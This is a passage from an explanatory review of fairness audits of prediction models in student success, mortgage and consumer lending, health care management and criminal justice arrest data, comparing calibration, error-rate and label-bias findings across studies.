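The forest's yes-or-no predictions have a clear group-level bias. The predicted share of graduates was 12 percentage points too high for white students and 4 points too high for Black students, so the predictions were 8 points too low for Black students relative to white students. But the bias may come from the cut-off rather than the underlying probabilities. If everyone in a group has a 72% chance of graduating, a model that predicts graduation whenever the chance is above 50% will predict it for all of them. Rounding each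 probability up or down exaggerates the more common outcome, and graduation was more common among white students.

Gándara and colleagues then tried four methods for reducing the gaps. Their main results apply these to the random forest:

- Reweighting gives more weight in training to students from disadvantaged groups who graduated. It had almost no effect, which suggests that a shortage of such examples was not a main cause of the gaps.
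- The disparate impact remover alters the other inputs so that their distributions overlap more between groups. It narrowed the gaps, most notably for Black students, but did not equalise predictions for every group.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction adds a fairness constraint to training. It was the most effective of the four, and reduced the gaps on all the measures without closing them.
- The meta-fair classifier adjusts predictions to satisfy a chosen fairness measure. It narrowed the gaps in error rates but not in the share of students predicted to graduate, and some of its results varied more from one split to the next.

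Reweighting, the disparate impact remover and exponentiated gradient reduction lowered accuracy by only 1% to 2%. The meta-fair classifier reportedly raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, which is hard to believe. A constraint cannot increase the best accuracy that a set of inputs allows, and four different model classes had all reached only about 77%. Unless the increase is explained, there is reason to be cautious about the method's fairness results too.

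All four methods treated students as either privileged (white and Asian) or unprivileged (everyone else). A method can therefore narrow the gap between the two categories and still leave differences within them, as the disparate impact remover did. In an interview with Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, Anahideh gave another reason for the remaining gaps, saying that the models may leave out campus climate, family support and distance from home.

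### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Bird and colleagues say their models were too optimistic about Black students relative to white students, while Gándara and colleagues say theirs were too pessimistic. The findings differ mainly because Bird and colleagues examine calibration and Gándara and colleagues examine error rates, the two measures that conflicted in the COMPAS dispute. Applying both measures to both studies removes most of the disagreement.

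| Predictions | Succeeded, among students predicted to fail | Predicted to fail, among students who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia courses, regression | Black 44%, white 51% | Black 21%, white 14% |
| Virginia degrees, regression | Black 10%, white 13% | Black 36%, white 20% |
| National sample, forest | Black 26%, white 47% | Black 19%, white 12% |

(Some of these figures are in the papers and the others follow by arithmetic from the rates they report. For Virginia, a prediction of failure means a score below the average success rate in the training data.)

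All three rows show the same pattern. Among students predicted to fail, Black students succeeded less often than white students, so the model seems to favour Black students. Yet among students who succeeded, Black students were more likely than white students to have been predicted to fail, so the model also seems to disadvantage them. Black students in these records succeed less often overall, so more of them have low scores, including more of those who go on to succeed. Bird and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had used the error rates common in earlier education studies.

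Psychologists had the same argument in the 1970s. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that Robert Thorndike objected to Cleary's criterion in 1971 and proposed that the ratio of people a test selects to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. Thorndike wrote that the two definitions would "always be in conflict". In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, which computer scientists reintroduced in 2016 as equal opportunity.

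The choice between the measures depends on what a college does with the prediction. If it offers tutoring to the students at highest risk, it needs to know whether students at the cut-off have the same risk whatever their race, which the narrow bands in Bird and colleagues' plots address. If it uses the prediction to reject applicants, each false prediction of failure denies a capable student a place, and Gándara and colleagues' data show that this would happen more often to Black and Hispanic students. Gándara and colleagues note that the same errors could bring those students additional help in a support programme. However, Bird and colleagues' results show that Black students can receive more help than white students and still receive less than their risk warrants.

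### What the recorded outcomes leave out

All of these audits compare predictions with grades or degrees. Thorndike also objected that Cleary's approach assumes the outcome is a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased, but less so than college grades. If so, correcting the over-prediction of Black students' grades could worsen predictions of what they have learned.

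Marini and colleagues mention a related problem: groups may choose courses that are graded more or less strictly. If more men than women take strictly graded courses, men's grade averages can fall below the regression line even when they have learned as much as women. Part of the over-prediction for men could then come from a flaw in the label, the grade average.

Bird and colleagues argue that their audit largely avoids this difficulty because they observe the outcome of interest itself. That is reasonable if the college only wants to know who will fail a course or leave without a degree. But a college deciding whom to help needs to know what would happen to a student without help, and advisers and tutors have already helped some of the students in its records. If past support reached one group more than another, the records would make that group look less at risk than it is.

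Admission studies also have a selective-labels problem, because they have college grades only for students who were admitted and chose to enrol. Community colleges face a similar problem when they decide whether new students must take remedial classes first, because a student sent to a remedial class has no grade yet in the college-level one. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* measured the effect with an experiment that compared placement by algorithm with placement by test score. Selective labels nearly doubled the error in predicting performance in college English but made almost no difference in mathematics. An analyst with only the ordinary course records could not have known which subject had the problem.

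## Audits of lending under regression and machine learning

Lending records show whether a borrower repaid, which is close to what the lender wants to know, so label bias is less of a worry than in crime prediction. The main difficulties are that credit files leave out information and that the outcomes of rejected applicants are unknown.

In lending, a group can also have lower credit scores even when the scores are biased in its favor. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (2025) reports median credit scores of 743 for white Americans, 671 for Hispanic Americans and 604 for Black Americans. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores underestimate Black borrowers' risk of default, so a more accurate score would probably show a larger gap.

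### Who gains from a better model

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues asked who would gain if US mortgage lenders replaced logistic regression with a random forest. They fitted both models to records of nearly 10 million mortgages and compared their predictions of each borrower's chance of default. The random forest was more accurate overall. It lowered the predicted risk for roughly two-thirds of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

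A lemma in the study explains why a better model creates losers as well as winners. Suppose a lender replaces a regression with a flexible model that makes the best possible prediction from the same inputs. Under squared loss,

new prediction = old prediction + u

where u averages zero and is uncorrelated with the old prediction. If u averaged −1 percentage point, subtracting 1 from every old prediction would have reduced the regression's error, so the fitting procedure would already have done it. If u tended to be higher where the old prediction was higher, the regression would already have steeper slopes. It follows that

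variance of new predictions = variance of old predictions + variance of u

The better model spreads predictions out around the same average, so unless it leaves every prediction unchanged, it must raise some people's predicted risk. In the mortgage data, predicted risk fell for more than half of borrowers, so the increases must have been larger on average than the decreases.

The lemma doesn't determine which group has more losers, because that depends on how each group's members are distributed across the patterns the new model can capture. Suppose two groups are the same size and a regression predicts a 10% chance of default for everyone. A forest then captures an interaction between income and existing debt that divides borrowers into a safer half, with a 4% default rate, and a riskier half, with a 16% rate. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B are in the safer half, the same percentages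 gain from the switch.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share whose predicted risk falls | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Average prediction, regression | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Average prediction, forest | 8.8% | 11.2% | 2.4 points |
| Actual default rate | 8.8% | 11.2% | 2.4 points |

The forest creates a 2.4-point disparity between A and B. It also removes a group-level prediction bias of the same size, because the regression's predictions were 1.2 points too high for A and 1.2 points too low for B. If the lender had wrongly recorded some of B's payments as missed, the same change in predictions could have added bias.

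The shares of winners and losers in the mortgage study therefore measure a change in disparity. They are compatible with a fall in bias, which is quite plausible because the forest predicted actual defaults better. Confirming a fall would require comparing each group's average prediction with its default rate under both models.

### Flexibility or a reconstruction of race

A random forest that isn't given borrowers' race can still raise predicted default risk for Black borrowers in two ways. It can fit curves and interactions in the financial variables, which Fuster and colleagues call flexibility, or it can combine other inputs into a stand-in for race, which they call triangulation. The distinction matters to regulators because a model that reconstructs race gets around the rule against using it.

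Models that include race help to separate the effect of the forest's flexibility from the effect of its working out people's race. If the forest's advantage came mostly from working out race, giving race directly to the logistic regression would remove most of that advantage. From this comparison, Fuster and colleagues attribute at most 30% of the gain from machine learning to the reconstruction of race. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, they acknowledge that the exact split depends on whether race or flexibility is added first, but say that this does not change the overall conclusion.

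By the earlier formula for group-blind prediction, a model that reconstructs race more fully has less group-level bias, provided the recorded outcomes are correct. This holds even though triangulation sounds like the more troubling of the two. Its effect on the size of the disparity is a separate question.

### Approvals and interest rates

Fuster and colleagues also simulated how lenders would act on the two sets of predictions. Among people who got a mortgage, the unequal effects on predicted risk carried over strongly into interest rates. But machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in the decision whether to lend at all, according to the VoxEU column.

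More widely spread predictions can have both effects. Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 12%. If a regression predicts 14% for a group of applicants, all of them are rejected. If a forest instead predicts 8% for half of them and 20% for the rest, the first half get loans and the rest are no worse off. But a borrower whose predicted risk rises from 5% to 9% still gets a loan and pays more for it.

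The models were trained only on mortgages that lenders had granted, so their predictions for people whom lenders would previously have turned away are extrapolations. Results also differ between markets. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) cites a study by Bono, Croxson and Giles of a large UK credit data set, in which machine learning improved on logistic scorecards without systematically worsening fairness across groups.

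### Thin credit files

A better model can't extract information that a credit file doesn't contain. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested how much this matters. They used credit reports on 50 million US consumers, linked to property and marketing data, and inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. To deal with selective labels, they counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years as having defaulted. This works because nearly all rejected mortgage applicants have some other form of credit.

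VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked minority applicants less accurately than other applicants (AUC of 0.805 versus 0.863). It was also less accurate for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for everyone else (0.787 versus 0.868).

Blattner and Nelson consider three sources for these gaps:

- Approximation error arises when one model for everybody fits a group worse than a model of its own would.
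- Data error arises when a group's credit files contain less useful information than they could.
- Irreducible error would remain even with the best data that anyone could collect.

(In Chen and colleagues' terms, data error and irreducible error are both noise, because no model can remove them with the present inputs.)

The test for approximation error used three models trained on data from about 365,000 mortgage applicants: a logistic regression on 35 variables, and a random forest and boosted trees on 219. All three had the same kind of accuracy gap between groups as the commercial score. Fitting a separate model to each group, or reweighting the training data so that both groups counted equally, had virtually no effect on the gap. The model therefore accounted for almost none of the difference in accuracy.

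Differences in credit files accounted for about half of the gap in accuracy between minority and other applicants. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for applicants with only one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was also less accurate for people with a serious past default (0.72) than for people with a clean history (0.82). Minority applicants were roughly twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts on file, and roughly twice as likely to have a serious past default.

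Blattner and Nelson divided applicants into nine types by the thickness of their credit files, whether they had held a mortgage, and their default history. They then calculated how large the gap in AUC between groups would be if the score were equally accurate for both groups within each type. For minority applicants, the gap would be 0.025 instead of 0.054, or 46% of its actual size. For low-income applicants, it would be 53% of its actual size. Blattner and Nelson call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, partly because subgroup AUCs do not add up neatly to the overall AUC.

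The other half is harder to explain. It was concentrated among people with clean files, for whom the task is to predict a first default, and adding records of payday loans did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, which makes their defaults inherently harder to predict. But they could not rule out that other data, such as day-to-day bank account activity, would help.

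Thin credit files can also perpetuate themselves. When lenders reject people for having little credit history, those people can't build the record that would get them approved next time.

### What more accurate scores would do

To estimate the value of better information, Blattner and Nelson modelled mortgage lenders who combine a credit score with everything else they know about an applicant. They needed to know how risky borrowers near the approval cut-off were. The Community Reinvestment Act requires regulators to examine whether banks serve poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more freely there shortly before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used the performance of these extra loans to estimate the risk.

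Near the cut-off, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of other borrowers defaulted. These rates are close, so there is little sign that lenders applied a stricter standard to minority applicants. However, the noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants.

Blattner and Nelson simulated two changes:

- When minority applicants' scores became as precise as everyone else's, their approval rate rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, which closed about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer rejections of people who were good risks. For low-income applicants the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders also made fewer loans to people who were bad risks.
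- When lenders could use only the credit score, the gaps in mistaken rejections grew. Other information about applicants, such as the size of their down payment, was therefore compensating for some of the noise in the score.

The simulation assumes perfect competition and keeps everyone's true risk the same. It also takes the extra precision as given, but someone would still have to find the data that provides it, and no data can provide all of it if part of the noise is irreducible. The results for low-income applicants deserve more caution because the examinations had a statistically weaker effect on lending to them.

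### Why an accuracy gap can hide a bias

Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models barely help does not show that leaving race out of a credit model is harmless. Their main measure, the AUC for each group, depends only on how a model ranks the members of that group. If a model underestimates everyone in the group by the same amount, correcting the error changes neither the ranking nor the AUC. Blattner and Nelson themselves note that an algorithm can rank applicants correctly even if its estimates are too high or too low on average.

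Noise alone can also produce group-level bias in a score. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, when noise was the only flaw in the scores, the same score still corresponded to different default rates in different groups, as long as the groups' true risks differed. This is the regression to the mean that Khani and Liang analysed. Here it makes a group-blind model underestimate the risk of the group that defaults more often and overestimate the risk of the other group.

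### An audit with the lender's own variables

The audit by Coots and colleagues found errors in these same directions. It examined an online US lending platform that automatically decides whom to approve and what interest rate to charge. The main data covered 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and included every variable the platform used to estimate risk. The platform is not allowed to ask borrowers their race or gender, so it estimated the probabilities of each from their names and, for race, also from where they lived.

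Coots and colleagues first compared the platform's returns across groups. If a lender estimates risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, it should earn about the same return on loans to every group. A lower return means the lender charged that group too little interest for its risk. The platform earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men.

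Comparing default rates would have been less informative, because they can differ between groups even when every risk estimate is correct. Bird and colleagues' comparison of students below a cut-off has the same problem. Comparing returns largely avoids it, because interest rates vary with risk.

The returns could still differ for other reasons, and Coots and colleagues tested two of them:

- The platform might deliberately accept lower returns on safer borrowers. It did aim for higher returns on riskier loans, but its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so this should have made their loans more profitable.
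- Black borrowers and men might be better at shopping around, and accept only cheap offers. The researchers estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and the pattern stayed the same.

That left the risk estimates to examine. The platform did not share its own risk score, so the researchers trained boosted trees on the same variables, without race or gender. This model was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform's interest rates showed the same pattern. Among people who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

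Coots and colleagues did not fit a simple regression for comparison, so their audit does not show how much the model's flexibility reduced the error. But the error remained with boosted trees and the lender's full set of variables, which is about as much flexibility as a lender would use in practice. They suggest, as one of many possible explanations, that borrowers with the same income and credit history may differ in whether family or friends can help them through a bad month, which credit files do not record.

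### Adding race and gender

When the researchers added the race and gender probabilities to the boosted trees, the estimates matched actual default rates in every group. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. Someone who compared the two models by AUC alone would have concluded that race and gender were irrelevant.

The earlier arithmetic for correcting a group's average shows why an error of this kind barely affects overall accuracy. At the 11% default rate found here, if a model underestimates the risk of a tenth of its borrowers by 2 percentage points, correcting the error lowers the average squared error by only about 0.04%.

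The corrected model would have changed who gets a loan and at what price. These are the estimated effects of switching to it:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

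Black borrowers in the 2019 data already paid more on average than white borrowers, 20.2% compared with 19.4%. Removing the bias, which favored Black borrowers, would have widened the gap. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what a lender owes its borrowers. Accurate estimates would help women, who currently pay more than their risk warrants, but Black applicants, who already face worse terms, would lose an advantage that comes from an error.

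The evidence comes from loans that one lender approved, so it cannot show whether the lender's approvals were biased. Inferred race is also inaccurate, so the measured gaps between races are probably smaller than the real ones. But Coots and colleagues cite similar errors in other credit scores, including scores for minority business owners and for women with poor credit histories, and the noise in credit data is a reason to expect such errors.

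### The legal bar

US lenders could not legally use the corrected model. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibit disparate treatment, which includes using race or gender to decide on a loan. According to Coots and colleagues, courts have interpreted the same statutes as also prohibiting disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that leave a protected group worse off and that the lender cannot justify by creditworthiness.

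The two prohibitions conflict here. The group-blind model charges women more than their risk justifies, which could count as disparate impact, but adding a gender variable to correct this would be disparate treatment. When Congress passed these laws, a loan officer decided each application, and keeping race and gender out of the decision was an obvious protection. A statistical model without those variables treats people with identical files identically, but it can still misestimate the risk of a whole group.

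To stay within the law, a lender can look for new variables that explain why the groups' default rates differ, though Coots and colleagues say it is unclear what these would be or how feasible it would be to collect them. It can also search for a less discriminatory group-blind model, but no such model can use a difference in risk that its inputs do not reveal. Outside mortgages, lenders may not record applicants' race or gender, so they have to infer both before they can detect a problem.

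### Four models of mortgage denials

Atif and Giudici compared four kinds of model on 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network to predict which applications lenders would deny. Race was not among the inputs. They then tested each model for fairness, and all four failed.

The test rejected the hypothesis that race had nothing to do with the size of a model's errors. Atif and Giudici measured each applicant's error as the distance between the predicted probability of denial and the actual outcome, coded as 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval. They ranked all the errors by size and measured how differently the two racial groups' errors accumulated along the ranking. Then they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times and repeated the measurement each time. If the hypothesis were true, the difference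 under the real labels should be similar to the differences under the shuffled ones. For every model, the real labels produced a larger difference than any shuffle.

The null hypothesis is that the size of the model's error is statistically independent of the applicant's race. This is much stricter than requiring no group-level prediction bias, and a model with perfectly correct probabilities can fail it. The published figures imply that lenders denied about 31% of minority applicants and 17% of the others. Suppose everyone in each group had exactly that chance of denial and a model predicted it exactly. The average size of the errors would be 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.43, for minority applicants and 2 × 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.28, for the others, so the test would reject this model too.

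Atif and Giudici conclude that the unfairness comes from the data and does not depend on the model. The consistency across the four models fits that view, but different denial rates would be enough to produce that consistency, even if each model's probabilities were as good as the data allow.

Their more conventional measures allow a closer look at bias because they can be used to calculate the share of each group that a model classified as denials. The last column shows group-level prediction bias for these yes-or-no predictions, which is the minority group's average error minus the other group's.

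| Model | AUC | Minority applicants classified as denials | Other applicants classified as denials | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.679 | 2% | 0.1% | −13 points |
| Neural network | 0.730 | 7% | 3% | −10 points |
| Boosted trees | 0.736 | 11% | 4% | −7 points |
| Random forest | 0.735 | 51% | 30% | +6 points |
| Actual denials | | 31% | 17% | |

The logistic regression has the smallest gap between groups in its predictions, but only because it predicts almost no denials for anyone. The boosted trees and the neural network come somewhat closer to the real difference between the groups. The forest predicts too many denials in both groups, probably because Atif and Giudici weighted denials in its training as if they were as common as approvals. They did not do this for the logistic regression. The weighting may also explain why the forest came closest to passing their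 test. Much of the variation in the table therefore comes from weights and cut-offs, which would matter less if a lender used the probabilities directly.

Atif and Giudici also removed one input at a time. Leaving out the purpose of the loan, such as buying or refinancing a home, raised their descriptive fairness score the most. But AUC fell by 5 to 8 points, and the difference that their test measures grew in all four models. In their simulation, where a tenth of the people belonged to the minority, models had scored as fairer on the descriptive measure after the researchers deliberately made the minority's predictions worse. The test, which allows for unequal group sizes, detected the damage.

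The outcome in these records is a lender's decision, whereas the other lending studies used repayment. If underwriters in New York denied minority applicants who would have repaid, using those denials to predict creditworthiness introduces label bias. Boosted trees that matched the actual denial rates more closely would then also reproduce the underwriters' mistakes more closely.

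## Audits in health care and criminal justice

In health care and criminal justice, the label used to train an algorithm is often a worse measure of the intended target than it is in lending. Health systems that want to find their sickest patients have much better records of costs than of illness, and courts that want to predict crime have records of arrests.

### A score that predicted costs

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and other payers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage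 the health of populations* (2019).

The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

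Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of illness, because people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. But clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

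They also simulated a programme without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the kind of swap that Bird and colleagues later applied to students. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably change the share by less, because the simulation chose patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, and that information is not available in advance.

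The software made these errors because its developers had trained it to predict medical costs, which it did well for both races. At the median score, medical costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor with only the cost records would have found almost nothing wrong.

Costs understated how ill Black patients were. On average, the Black patients in these data had 58% more chronic conditions than the white patients but cost only 12% more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. They had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty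 makes it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

### Why a better cost model would keep the error

The fitting error was small for both races, so nearly all the bias was label error. Black patients' costs were 3% to 4% higher than those of white patients with the same score, and a more flexible cost model could correct at most this fitting error. Even a perfect cost model would give the same score to a Black patient and a white patient who will each cost $10,000, although the Black patient is likely to be sicker.

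Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, again without race. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions in data they had kept out of training. They counted costs from emergency visits and hospital stays as avoidable.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
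|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict, but none was far behind the best model on the other outcomes. The share of Black patients in the top group varied much more, and was nearly twice as high when the model predicted chronic conditions as when it predicted total costs. The new cost model had the advantage of being trained on the hospital's own patients, whereas the commercial developers had used national data. Yet it placed no more Black patients in the top group than the commercial score did.

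Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the same share of each score band had been picked at random, 18.3% would have been Black, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band had been picked instead, 26.9% would have been Black.

The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By its calculation, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. This change alone reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

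*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* later compared these labels and found that the choice between them affected errors by race as well as by sex. The cost model under-predicted Black patients' conditions, relative to white patients', by 0.47 more than the model trained on conditions did (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.58). The cost model also made errors in the same groups of patients as the commercial score, as one would expect if the errors come from the label.

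*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares groups by how easily a model can learn from their data. Black and white patients at high predicted risk differed clearly on this measure when the label was costs. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero, but differences remained among patients at lower risk.

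A care management programme should ideally choose the patients it would help most, but a label based on the number of chronic conditions measures illness, not benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients would benefit most. If some very sick patients would benefit little, a model that perfectly predicted illness would still choose some of the wrong people.

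### Four algorithms for surgical readmission

Other medical studies have compared several algorithms on the same records. Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of surgery. They used records of 112,077 patients from a US surgical registry, of whom 67.2% were white, 9.2% were Black and 5.6% were listed as "other". The registry did not record race for the remaining 18%.

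They fitted a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. With every algorithm, AUC and both error rates differed significantly between racial groups. Patients in the "other" category had the lowest false positive rate with all four algorithms. Their false negative rate was higher than that of Black patients with every algorithm except boosted trees. With some algorithms, Black patients had a higher false positive rate than white patients.

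Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, reviews these results and adds that the neural network had the smallest disparities. The random forest, boosted trees and regression all had larger ones, so the results do not divide neatly between simple and flexible models.

Lucas and colleagues also applied the four-fifths rule from US employment law. A model fails if one group's rate of favourable predictions is less than about 80% or more than about 125% of another's. Their models passed the comparison between Black and white patients and failed only for the "other" category, which was small and may have included patients whose race the hospital had recorded wrongly. But the rule measures disparity, not error, and Ahmed points out that none of the measures in the study tests calibration.

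Readmission is an uncertain label for complications, because a patient who has trouble getting back to a hospital may have a complication without being readmitted. Ahmed warns that surgical models could have the same flaw as the cost score wherever unequal access to care affects the recorded outcomes.

### Five algorithms with little attention to bias

Barton, Hamza and Guevel (2023), in *Racial Equity in Healthcare Machine Learning*, examined what happens when analysts make little effort to reduce racial bias. They used a US health survey with 399,896 respondents to predict who had no health coverage. Because this outcome concerns access to care, the study provides little evidence about clinical prediction, but it is a large comparison of algorithms on the same data. The table shows each algorithm's AUC, a measure of how well it ranked respondents, within four of the six racial and ethnic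 groups.

| Algorithm | White | Hispanic | Black | American Indian or Alaskan Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.831 | 0.801 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Random forest | 0.805 | 0.791 | 0.758 | 0.705 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.772 | 0.730 | 0.739 | 0.667 |
| Support vector machine | 0.759 | 0.748 | 0.713 | 0.671 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.668 | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.588 |

(K-nearest neighbours predicts a person's outcome from the outcomes of the most similar people in the training data.)

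Boosted trees were the most accurate for every group. They ranked Black respondents better than naive Bayes ranked white respondents, so the choice of algorithm mattered for Black respondents. But the gap in accuracy between white and Black respondents was 0.047 with boosted trees and only 0.017 with k-nearest neighbours, which ranked both groups poorly.

Barton and colleagues suspect that the gaps arose mainly because most of the training data came from white respondents, but they did not test this. They trained each model on only 3% of the survey, which would include about 200 American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents and 60 Pacific Islanders. They could have tested their explanation by training on larger samples, as Chen and colleagues did. The study also did not include logistic regression, and AUC does not measure group-level bias.

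### A mortality model and three older scores

Intensive care units have long used points-based scores to judge how ill a patient is. In *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality*, Allen, Mataraso and colleagues (2020) compared boosted trees with three of these scores on 28,460 intensive care patients, 18% of them nonwhite. The outcome was death in hospital, a more trustworthy label than cost or readmission. They measured bias as the difference in false negative rates between white and nonwhite patients.

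| Method | AUC | Difference in false negative rates | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.78 | 1.6 points | No |
| APACHE | 0.70 | 1.9 points | No |
| SAPS II | 0.66 | 3.8 points | Yes |
| MEWS | 0.58 | 7.4 points | Yes |

Boosted trees were clearly less biased on this measure than SAPS II and MEWS. They were about as biased as APACHE, although much more accurate. A non-significant difference also does not prove the claim in the paper's title that the method is unbiased.

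The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm, because several other things changed with it:

- The inputs differed. The boosted trees used age and hourly readings of 13 measurements over ten hours, while each older score has its own fixed list of variables. If a value was missing, the older scores counted it as zero points, but the trees could allow for the gap.
- The training population differed. The trees learned from patients at the same hospital where the researchers tested them. The older scores used points that other researchers had set using other patients, in the case of SAPS II as early as 1993. Allen and colleagues did convert each score into a probability of death using the hospital's own records, but this left the points themselves unchanged.
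- The researchers also adjusted the training data for the trees. Within each age band, they weighted patients so that race and death were statistically independent.

Without the weights, the difference in false negative rates was 2.3 points, which was also not statistically significant. The weights therefore account for only a small part of the advantage over MEWS and SAPS II. A fairer test of the algorithm would be to fit a regression to the same hourly readings and compare its bias with that of the trees. Allen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and a neural network and found both less accurate than the trees, but they do not discuss the bias of either.

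Dascena, the company whose staff developed the algorithm, led the study. The company had an interest in a favourable result, which is a reason to want an independent replication, especially since all the data came from one hospital.

### What race adds to a clinical model

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) comes closer to testing whether a more complex model helps a particular group. It compared four ways of handling race when predicting whether colorectal cancer would return after surgery. Leaving race out led to worse calibration and higher false negative rates for minority patients than for white patients. Including it as an ordinary variable improved both. Letting race interact with the other variables, or fitting a separate model to each group, did not help further.

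This pattern fits the earlier result that a group indicator is enough to correct a regression's average error for each group. Another explanation, given in the paper, is that the groups were probably too small for the more complex models to show an advantage.

Models that read medical images may be able to infer a patient's group even when they aren't given it. Ahmed cites work in which neural networks identified patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, for reasons that nobody has explained. Such strong proxies can help correct a group's average when the labels are sound, but they made label bias worse in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments.

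### Arrest as a label for offending

An offence leads to an arrest only if someone reports it or an officer sees it, and the police then identify and arrest a suspect. Any of these steps can differ between two groups. The police also arrest some people for things they did not do.

Researchers usually cannot measure the resulting label bias, because the records omit crimes that the police never learned about. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that estimated offending from other sources. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that the police concentrated on certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. The other study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after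 accounting for actual speeding.

A common response to an inaccurate risk score is to give the model more information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how this can backfire when the label is arrest. Suppose two areas have different levels of policing but the same rate of offending, and people with a record in each area commit an average of 6 offences over some period. Two people, one from each area, have each been arrested twice. Suppose also that a person's future offending tends to be halfway between their past offending and the average.

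| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 50% | 25% |
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offences | 5 | 7 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.75 |

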